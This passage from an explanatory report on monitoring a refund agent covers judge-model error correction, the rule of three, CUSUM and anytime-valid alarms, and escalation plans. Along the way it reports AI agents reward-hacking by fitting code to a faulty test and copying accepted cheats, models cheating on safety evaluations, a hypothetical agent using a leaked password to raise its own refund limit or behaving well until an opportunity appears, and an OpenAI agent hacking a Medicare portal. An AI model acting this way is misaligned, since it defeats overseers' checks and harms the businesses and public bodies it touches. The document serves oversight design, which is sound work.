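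The evidence from agent runs is more reassuring. Wang and colleagues found no systematic leniency by judges toward their own model family. Their Qwen judge was harsher on its own family, and its rate of wrongly accepting failed runs was 8.8 percentage points lower for that family than for others. Perhaps it is harder to be partial about whether an agent finished a task than about which answer is better. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that found family preference even with written scoring criteria. Using a judge from another family is a sensible precaution for the shop, but the shop still needs to compare the judge's grades with people's.

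#### Long records

Judges do worse on long runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of *AgentRewardBench* in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18–48% among the longest. They didn't rerun the analysis, and they caution that length may not be the only cause. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when judges graded individual steps. On the longest quarter of runs, the judges' accuracy fell by 4–13 points, and their success at finding the first error fell by 11–22 points. *DeFA* (2026), a method designed to locate the failing step, found it in only 17% of runs with 33–130 steps.

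The refund agent usually needs only a few steps, which should make its work easier for the judge to grade. A dispute that runs to 40 messages is likely to be harder, so the shop should measure the judge's errors on long cases separately.

### Correcting the judge's count

If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can work back from the flagged share to the failure rate. The judge flags real failures at the rate of its sensitivity and correct requests at a rate of 1 − specificity, so

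flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

where p is the true failure rate. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. For the refund agent, it gives (0.0239 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0039 / 0.78 = 0.5%, the correct rate.

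A small error in the specificity makes the estimate badly wrong. If the shop assumes a specificity of 98.5%, the formula gives 1.13%. If it assumes 97.5%, the formula gives −0.14%, which is impossible. The estimate is this sensitive because the numerator is the flagged share minus the false alarms, and nearly all the flags are false alarms. An error in the sensitivity matters much less, and assuming 70% instead of 80% gives 0.57%.

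The shop can't easily measure the judge's specificity precisely enough. After people have graded 1,000 correct requests, the estimate is still uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on three cases, and three of the four rates corrected with it came out negative. The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because the formula then gives zero or less, however many failures there are.

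Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected estimate is more precise than the human grades alone. With the refund agent's numbers, the correction would need nearly seven times as many human grades to reach the same precision as using those grades alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. The correction helps most when failures are common and the judge is accurate.

The formula stays valid when the failure rate changes, provided that the judge's error rates don't. But a new agent may fail in ways that are harder to spot, which would change those error rates. Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents and applied one set of error rates to all of them. The corrected success rates were off by as much as 24.5 points, and none of the 250 repetitions ranked the agents in the right order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also used one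 set of error rates to compare two models on biology questions, and got a confident result that favoured the wrong one. The shop would therefore need to measure the judge's error rates again after an update to the refund agent.

### Combining machine grades with human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to know those rates. It starts from the judge's flagged share and uses the human-graded sample to correct the judge's average error:

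estimated failure rate = flagged share of all requests + (failure rate in the human sample − flagged share in the same sample)

Suppose that over ten days an automated judge flags 2.39% of 100,000 requests as failures. People grade a random 1,000 of those requests and find 5 failures, while the judge flags 24 of the same 1,000. The estimated failure rate is 2.39% + (0.5% − 2.4%) = 0.49%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the human sample is drawn at random from the same requests the judge graded. Reusing human grades from last spring could bias it.

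An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is more precise than the correction formula. But by their variance formula, the shop would still need about four times as many human grades as it would without the judge for the same precision, because the false alarms add so much noise. A tuned version solves this by multiplying both flagged shares by a weight. For the refund agent, the best weight is about 0.17, so the estimate relies mostly on the human grades.

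With many machine grades, the tuned version saves a share of the human grades roughly equal to the squared correlation between the machine's grades and people's. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this figure to choose between automatic measures of translation quality. For the refund agent it is 13%, which would save 13 of the 100 daily human grades, or $19.50 a day. If the judge costs more than a fifth of a cent per request, grading those 13 by hand is cheaper. Raising the judge's sensitivity from 80% to 100% would increase the saving to only 20%, while raising its specificity to 99.9% would increase it to 64%.

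Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worthwhile when the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades, which is far too few for rare failures. If 0.5% of requests fail, a sample of 15 will contain no failures 93% of the time. Arawjo also warns against using raw judge scores just because the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was often greatest when agreement looked almost perfect.

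Rao and colleagues leave open how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring. For estimating a low failure rate, the judge is most useful for choosing which requests people grade. The shop can treat flagged and passed requests as two groups and apply Neyman allocation, which is close to what Ameur and colleagues propose. Of the 100 daily grades, about 22 go to the 239 flagged requests and 78 to the 9,761 passed ones. After reweighting, these 100 grades estimate the failure rate as precisely as about 310 grades from simple random sampling. Graders also find nearly four failures a day instead of one every two days.

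The weights depend only on the chances of selection, so the estimate remains unbiased even if the judge gets worse. But it varies a lot from day to day, because a failure among the passed requests turns up only about once every 13 days and counts as 125, which raises that day's estimate by 1.25 points. The shop should read this estimate over a month. It should also keep most of its human grades on requests that the judge passed, because a new kind of failure that the judge can't recognise will appear only among those requests.

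## How much a clean test record proves

As long as graders find some failures, the shop can estimate the agent's failure rate. After an improvement to the agent, they may find none for weeks, but the rate could still be above zero. When someone suggests dropping the remaining approvals, the shop needs to know how high the rate could be even though the sample contained no failures.

### The rule of three

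If the agent fails a share p of requests, and each request is independent of the others, the chance that n graded requests are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95% upper limit, is the solution of

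(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in n independent cases, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A shop that grades 200 refund requests a day and finds no failures in 15 days has 3,000 clean cases, so its upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a day, that limit still allows up to ten bad refunds a day.

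| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 200 a day | Failures this rate would cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2 days | 100 a day |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15 days | 10 a day |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 5 months | 1 a day |
| One in a million | 3 million | 41 years | 1 every 100 days |

For $50 refunds, 15 clean days are reassuring. Ten bad refunds a day would cost $500, and the true number may be much lower. The last row covers failures that the shop can hardly tolerate, such as sending one customer's bank details to another. Grading every request instead of 200 a day would shorten the 41 years to 300 days, but it would cost $4.5 million at $1.50 per request.

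One failure among the n cases raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The shop should fix the number of cases in advance and count every failure among them. If it instead restarts the count after each failure and waits for 3,000 clean cases in a row, an agent that fails 0.1% of the time will produce such a run in about three months on average, without getting any better. The rule also assumes perfect grading. If graders catch only four failures in five, the limit rises by a quarter.

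### Why long operation isn't enough

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that software meets the strictest safety requirements. The best known requires civil aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

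Their calculation starts from an observer who has no prior opinion about the software. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the observer can give even odds that the software will run without failure for as long again as it already has. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, someone must first observe a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years with one machine. For the shop, the formula gives even odds that the first failure after 3,000 clean requests will come within the next 3,000, or about seven hours' work. The chance of getting through a day of 10,000 requests without a failure is 23%.

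People usually have some evidence about software before they test it, such as its makers' good record, separate versions written by several teams, or proofs that parts of the design are correct. Littlewood and Strigini find that each helps less than it seems to. If ten earlier projects by the same method all succeeded, the same kind of reasoning gives the eleventh only an 11 in 12 chance. Separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A proof covers a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining all this evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Someone who wants to claim a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must have more or less believed in the million hours before testing began.

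Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), made a similar calculation for self-driving cars at RAND, an American research institute. US drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Cars that do kill people occasionally would need far longer:

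| What the test has to show | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The third row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't show their cars are safe by test driving alone. They also point out that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as it improves.

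*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the same formula as the rule of three. The two figures in the billions each assume nearly 100 deaths, enough for the normal distribution to work reasonably well. A better method can reduce the required mileage somewhat, but evidence about deaths still has to come from miles actually driven.

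### What Waymo's average hides

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven enough to test these predictions. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026.

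That is strong evidence about injuries. The mileage is well above what Kalra and Paddock required to show a 20% improvement, and Waymo's improvement is much larger. Waymo made the comparison itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, also found a large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Even if no one had died, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show that the cars are no worse than the average driver of 2013.

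On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The state's motor vehicle department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

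The crash record and the ban are consistent. The record averages over all miles, and closed freeways make up very few of them, so the cars could handle closed freeways badly without noticeably changing the 82%. A car that drives into a work zone but hits nobody also doesn't count as an injury crash. Even in ordinary conditions, results vary widely by city. The insurance institute found 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

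The shop's 3,000 clean cases could hide something similar. If 50 of the day's 10,000 requests involve gift vouchers, about 15 of the graded cases did too. Fifteen clean cases show only that the agent gets fewer than about 18% of voucher requests wrong. (The rule of three gives 20%, which is slightly too high for small samples.) The agent could get one voucher request in six wrong and still be within the overall limit of 0.1%. So the shop should work out a separate limit for each kind of request where it suspects a weakness or where a mistake would be unusually serious.

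### When failures come together

The rule of three assumes that requests fail independently, so one bad refund doesn't make the next any more or less likely to be bad. That assumption is doubtful when thousands of requests go through the same model, and more doubtful if agents can see each other's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests accepted only a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or stop and report the fault. Agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

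When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' submissions from the previous round. Submissions that had passed the visible tests were labelled "accepted". In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

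Agents who saw another agent's cheat sometimes cheated too, even when a reviewer had rejected it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw one of them in the file also cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty file, 70% of the time compared with 32%. That difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

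Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results also depend heavily on the task and the model. On a second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.6% on how often it would cheat in such cases. Vaid acknowledges that it is an open question whether accepted mistakes spread in the same way among agents that do other kinds of work.

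But it could easily matter to the shop. If the refund agent looks up how the shop settled similar requests, a bad refund that nobody noticed becomes a precedent. A test of the agent on its own wouldn't reveal this. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Similarly, the shop could let the agent look up only past refunds that a person has graded.

Clustering of this kind can make a clean record very weak evidence. Suppose the agent fails 10% of requests on one day in 20 and none on other days, so that its average failure rate is 0.5%. If failures were independent at that rate, the chance of 3,000 clean cases over 15 days would be about three in ten million. With the failures bunched into bad days, it is the chance of 15 good days in a row, 0.95^15, or 46%. The shop effectively has 15 observations instead of 3,000, and can conclude only that fewer than about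 18% of days are bad. To learn more, it has to grade on more days, because grading more requests per day would hardly help.

### When the agent changes

A clean test record applies only to the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a software fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper bound on how much worse it could be than the old one. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing it fail.

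Waymo had already stopped freeway rides once, in May, to improve how its cars handled construction zones. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that the company had by then identified at least 13 cases of cars driving into closed sections of highway, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The US road safety regulator said the cars may have failed to detect the closure signs or given priority to avoiding other hazards. The millions of miles driven before the repair were little evidence of whether it worked, and by November California had found the problem serious enough for a ban.

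Replacing an agent's model can change its behavior much more than a repair does, even if both models come from the same developer. When Vaid showed agents a single cheat that had been accepted, 96% of those built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, compared with 58% of those built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The experiment tempted the agents to cheat, which ordinary requests seldom do, so the shop can't treat these figures as failure rates for refunds. But if it switched from one of these models to the other to save money, it would have no grounds for applying the old model's test record to the new one.

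The UK's AI Security Institute has also found cheating in all its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, in which GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. It would be rash to assume that the next model will never cheat.

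The pace of updates therefore limits how much the shop can learn from sampling. If its supplier replaces the model every two months, the shop can grade at most 12,000 requests per version. Even if it finds no errors, the upper limit on the rate of bad refunds is still 0.025%, or two or three a day, and the count restarts with the next version. Some of the old evidence must carry over when the change is small, but nobody has a good way to tell how much. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and the problem is surely worse for language models.

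### An agent that waits for an opportunity

The failures so far have been spread over the agent's ordinary work, so a large enough sample would find them. A failure could instead depend on a rare event. For example, once in 100,000 requests, or about every ten days, an error message from the order database might contain a password that lets the agent raise its own refund limit. If the agent uses the password every time and the shop grades 2% of requests, it will take an average of 50 such requests, or about 500 days, for one to land in the sample.

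More sampling would shorten the wait, but until the password appears, an agent that would always use it behaves the same as one that never would. Both produce the same 15 clean days, so those days give no reason to think the agent is one rather than the other. This holds whether the agent is deliberately waiting for an opportunity or just has a disposition that nothing has triggered yet. Vaid's agents were of the second kind, since most behaved well until the shared file showed them a way to pass. If the agent can recognise tests, even an artificial opportunity may not trigger the behaviour.

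### Getting more from fewer cases

One way around the limit is to estimate how close the agent came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates the probability that a model would produce some bad behaviour in response to each of many prompts. Ordinary grading records only a pass or a fail for each case, so it would usually miss a probability of one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger, so they could extrapolate to far more prompts than they had tested.

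The shop might run its refund agent many times on each of 1,000 old requests, using simulated tools, and find that on the worst request the agent fails once in 10,000 runs. Among 10,000 requests, it might fail on the worst one once in 1,000 runs. If the pattern continues, a million requests, or 100 days' work, will include one on which the agent fails once in ten runs. A single pass through the 10,000 requests would probably have shown no failures.

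The method assumes that the pattern continues and that future requests resemble those in the sample. An error message containing a password may resemble none of them. If the sample has no such message, the probabilities of ordinary mistakes with late returns don't help predict what the agent will do with one. Measuring a one-in-10,000 probability by repetition also takes tens of thousands of runs per request. Researchers can calculate the probability of a fixed piece of text directly from the model, but a refund takes several steps and involves outside tools. Each new model also requires a new forecast.

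If the shop can think of the dangerous opportunity, it can do much better by creating it. The overall rate of such failures is

how often the opportunity arises × how often the agent takes it

The shop plants the password in 300 simulated requests. If the agent never uses it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% for the second factor. The first factor is one in 100,000, so the combined rate is below one in 10 million. Random sampling would need 30 million clean cases to show the same thing. Tests aimed at severe cases are therefore the most efficient evidence the shop can get. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations and staged scenarios for cars for similar reasons.

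However, the result covers only opportunities that somebody thought of, in versions close enough to the real ones that the agent treats them alike. Waymo's experience suggests that the second condition is hard to meet. By May, the company knew that construction closures were a weak point and could have staged as many as it liked, but its cars still drove into one later in the year. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used. They suggested limited pilot programmes, and rules that regulators revise as they learn.

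Hard limits don't depend on predicting what the agent will do. If the payment tool refuses anything above $200, the shop needs to show that this check works, rather than that the agent would attempt a $50,000 refund less than once in a million requests. A check that compares two numbers is far simpler to test than a language model. The limit helps with the password only if no password available to the agent can change it.

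The shop also needs a daily cap, because an agent that paid the full $200 on all 10,000 requests would spend $2 million in a day without breaking the limit on each payment. At $50 each, the agent's 6,980 small refunds normally come to about $349,000 a day, so a cap of $400,000 would leave room for busy days and prevent most of that loss. The shop could still lose up to $400,000 in a day if every payment were wrong, but it would know that figure before the agent started work.

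There is little evidence on how well such limits hold up against an agent that is trying to get round them. *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, a post by the security researcher Dang on the blog of Dang's own company, describes an experiment in which five frontier models were told to cheat and their tool calls were checked against one fixed policy. The policy cut successful cheats by roughly 79%, so about a fifth got through. A fixed policy stops only what its rules describe. It can cap a payment, but no simple rule can detect that the agent refused a refund the customer was owed or told the customer something false. For those failures, the shop still depends on graded samples and on how quickly it reacts to them.

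## Setting alarms and stopping the agent

Grading limits the damage from a fault only if someone acts on the grades. The shop needs a rule for when the daily grades trigger an alarm, and a plan for how to respond. A more sensitive rule catches faults sooner but raises more false alarms.

### Counting failures each day

Suppose graders check 200 random requests a day and the agent normally gets 0.5% wrong. They will find one failure a day on average, but none on some days and three on others. If failures are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of finding exactly k failures when the average is m:

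e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With an average of one failure a day, the chance of five or more in a day is 0.37%, so an alarm set at five goes off falsely about once in 273 days. If the failure rate rises to 2%, the average becomes four a day and the chance of five or more is 37%. The alarm then takes 2.7 days on average to go off, though about one such fault in 25 would go undetected for more than a week.

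| Alarm when a day's sample has at least | False alarm every | Average time to catch a rise to 2% | Average time to catch a rise to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures | 12 days | 1.3 days | 3 days |
| 4 failures | 53 days | 1.8 days | 7 days |
| 5 failures | 273 days | 2.7 days | 19 days |
| 6 failures | 4.6 years | 4.7 days | 60 days |

Graders finish each sample the next day, so detection takes up to a day longer. The false alarm figures assume the normal failure rate is known. If that rate is actually 0.6%, the five-failure rule raises a false alarm every 129 days.

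The five-failure rule works well for large, sudden faults but is slow to catch small ones, because it considers each day's count separately. A day with four or more failures normally happens about once in 53 days. Three days in a row with four failures each would be strong evidence of a fault but wouldn't set off the alarm.

### The cumulative sum chart

The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which carries evidence over from one day to the next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces today's monitoring of language models back to the same problem, which is to detect a change quickly without too many false alarms. The shop can set up a chart like this:

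1. It chooses the smallest rise worth catching, in this case a doubling from one failure a day to two.
2. It sets a daily allowance between those two figures, at 1.5.
3. It starts a score at zero. Each day it adds the number of failures and subtracts the allowance. If the result is negative, it resets the score to zero.
4. It raises the alarm when the score reaches 5.

score today = max(0, score yesterday + failures today − 1.5)

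Here is a week in which the failure rate has doubled:

| Day | Failures found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 (alarm) |

No single day came close to five failures. While the agent works normally, the score tends to drop by half a point a day, so it stays near zero. After the failure rate doubles, the score tends to rise by half a point a day. Without the reset at zero, a long good spell would push the score far below zero, which could hide a later fault.

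This chart raises a false alarm about once in 274 days and catches a rise to 2% in 2.7 days on average, the same as the five-failure rule. But it catches a rise to 1% in about 9 days instead of 19, without the shop having to grade more requests.

The chart still assumes a fixed normal rate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* cites work suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn, drift or face people who adapt to them. A rush of voucher refunds after Christmas could also raise the failure rate without any change in the agent. The alarm would correctly signal that more refunds were going wrong, but rolling back the latest update wouldn't help.

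### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

The shop may want to check the results after every grade instead of once a day. Doing this with an ordinary statistical test causes more false alarms, because each check is another chance for random variation to trigger one. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrated this on simulated data in which nothing changed. An ordinary test with a 10% limit on false alarms stayed within that limit when run once, but quickly exceeded it when run repeatedly as the data came in.

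*Who Drifted* (2026) tried the same kind of comparison on systems that evaluate language models. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, compares recent results with their normal range. It raised alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another, although nothing had changed in any of them.

An anytime-valid test avoids the problem by limiting the chance that a false alarm *ever* happens. One simple version works like a bet against the agent. The shop starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 4 after each failure, and multiplies it by 0.985 after each correct request. These numbers compare how likely each result is at a 2% failure rate and at 0.5%: 2/0.5 = 4 and 98/99.5 = 0.985. If the rate is still 0.5%, the score neither grows nor shrinks on average:

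0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × 0.985 = 1

By a theorem called Ville's inequality, such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, no matter how long the test runs or how often anyone looks. If the agent fails 2% of requests from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 270 grades, or less than a day and a half.

A fault that starts later is harder to catch. On a normal day with one failure, the score shrinks to about a fifth of its value, so after a good month it is practically zero and a new fault would take weeks to raise it again. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution from 1971, which is to start a new test every day, keep the old ones running, and raise the alarm when any of them does. If each test has at most a 1 in 273 chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for a false alarm is at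 least 273 days. Each test's score must then reach 273 instead of 20, and catching a rise to 2% takes about 2.4 days. That is slightly faster than the daily count, and the shop can act in the middle of a day.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test doesn't require the shop to know the normal failure rate. The shop first calculates an upper limit on that rate from a set of earlier graded cases. After each new grade, it calculates a lower limit on the current rate, using a method that stays valid however often the shop checks. It raises the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. Harmless changes don't trigger the alarm, for example when customers start returning more shoes and the agent handles the returns correctly. The test also works when grades arrive late, as they can for refunds, which a bank may reverse weeks afterwards.

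The drawback is lower sensitivity. If the shop's 1,000 earlier cases contain five failures, the normal rate could be as high as about 1.2%, so the test would treat a doubling from 0.5% to 1% as possibly normal. The version for gradually changing conditions also tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began. After 100 days at 0.5%, a rise to 2% would take 50 days just to bring that average up to 1%.

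Later work addresses both weaknesses. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method that checks for a change at any earlier date, with a shorter expected delay when the harm is larger. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds prediction-powered inference to the same kind of test, which can then raise the alarm earlier with a similar guarantee. For the refund agent, adding the judge's verdicts would again help only a little.

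If the alarm relies on a judge model, the judge may have changed rather than the agent. *Who Drifted* tested whether monitoring methods could detect a subtle loosening of a judge's standards. A carefully calibrated relative of the CUSUM chart raised few false alarms but detected the change in only 8% of streams on one dataset and 40% on the other. The anytime-valid test did better when it had enough reference cases. The shop can run a similar check by giving the judge the same already graded requests every day and seeing whether its verdicts change, which would mean the fault is in the judge.

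The CUSUM chart is probably enough for 200 human grades a day. The anytime-valid tests are worth the extra work if people watch the results all day, or if the shop has promised someone a limit on false alarms.

### Alarms on single acts

Some acts, such as trying to open another customer's account, should raise an alarm the first time. IMDA suggests alerts for attempts at unauthorised access and for too many repeated tool calls within a set time. The shop could add alerts for attempts to pay more than $200 without approval, attempts to change the refund rules, and payments with no run record.

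For each of these, the shop can block the act or review it afterwards. Blocking prevents the harm, but the check must finish within seconds and can use only what has happened so far. A reviewer has the full record and the ledger, but by then the money has gone. The choice depends on how much disruption wrong blocks cause. If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, ten customers a day wait for a member of staff, which is worth it to prevent unauthorised payments. If it wrongly flags 5%, 500 customers wait and handling them takes 25 staff hours a day. The shop would then do better to let flagged requests through and review some of them later, unless the harm would be severe.

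Researchers have also applied sequential tests within a single run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms to detect surprising behaviour as an agent works. The method learns what is normal from healthy runs alone, so it needs no examples of failures. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a related method in which a second model scores the work after each step. With *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), an operator can check for an alarm after every tool call, then stop the agent or pass the case to a person before it gives a final answer.

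These methods suit long tasks in which problems build up gradually. The refund agent usually takes only a few steps, and the payment matters most, so a fixed check before each call to the payment tool is simpler and easier to test.

When a check blocks an agent's action, it should still alert someone. The agent has shown that it will attempt the action, and it may find a route that the check doesn't cover.

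### Levels of response

IMDA recommends matching the response to the risk: a scheduled review for minor alerts, a temporary halt for serious ones, and termination with a fallback for catastrophic failures. For the shop, that might look like this:

| Level | Example | Software does at once | Who responds | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One probe fails, then passes | Adds it to a list | Refund team, next working day | After two days, it becomes a medium alarm |
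| Medium | The CUSUM score reaches 5 | Holds new refunds for 24 hours before sending them | Person on call, within an hour | Calls a second person, then pauses payments after two hours |
| High | The agent attempts unauthorised access, or run records go missing | Pauses all payments | Person on call, within 15 minutes | Calls a manager, and payments stay paused |

The last column is the easiest to forget. An alarm that relies on a person to stop the agent won't work while that person is asleep. Software should pause the agent when the time to respond runs out, and only a person should be able to restart it. An unnecessary pause leaves the shop with a backlog, while a runaway agent could cost it the full daily cap of $400,000.

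Each hour of a pause, however, adds about 417 requests to the backlog, which take 21 hours of staff time to clear by hand. The shop should therefore pause as little of the agent's work as it safely can, for example only voucher refunds if those are the problem. It should withdraw the agent's access to the payment tool instead of telling the agent to stop, since a faulty agent may not obey. It should let payments already under way finish, so that the ledger and the run records still match.

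If the fault began with an update, the quickest repair is to restore the model, prompt, refund rules and tools together to the last version that worked. Many software teams put each change behind a feature flag, a switch that turns the change off without a new release. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude on call*, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a flag that someone had turned on that morning, and an engineer asked a colleague to turn it off. Three minutes later, Claude confirmed that the fix had worked. Going back won't help if customers have found a new way to trick the agent, and it may be impossible if the supplier has retired the old model.

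Someone also has to undo the harm. In the 2.7 days before the alarm, a rise to 2% causes about 400 extra bad refunds, but the graders will have seen only about a dozen failures, and the rest are among 27,000 requests. If the failures the graders found all involve the same kind of request and the same version, staff can use the run records to list and check every similar case. Most of the money already paid out is lost, but staff can cancel wrong refunds that the shop is still holding and pay customers whom the agent wrongly refused.

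### The Medicare breach

The people who need to know about a fault may work for another organisation. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government found out only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible, that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

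| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
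| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs, so it had the evidence all along. But no alarm brought this run to anyone's attention in June. The agent's failed attempt on the first agency was an obvious point to raise one, and a quick enough response might have stopped the agent before it reached the Medicare portal.

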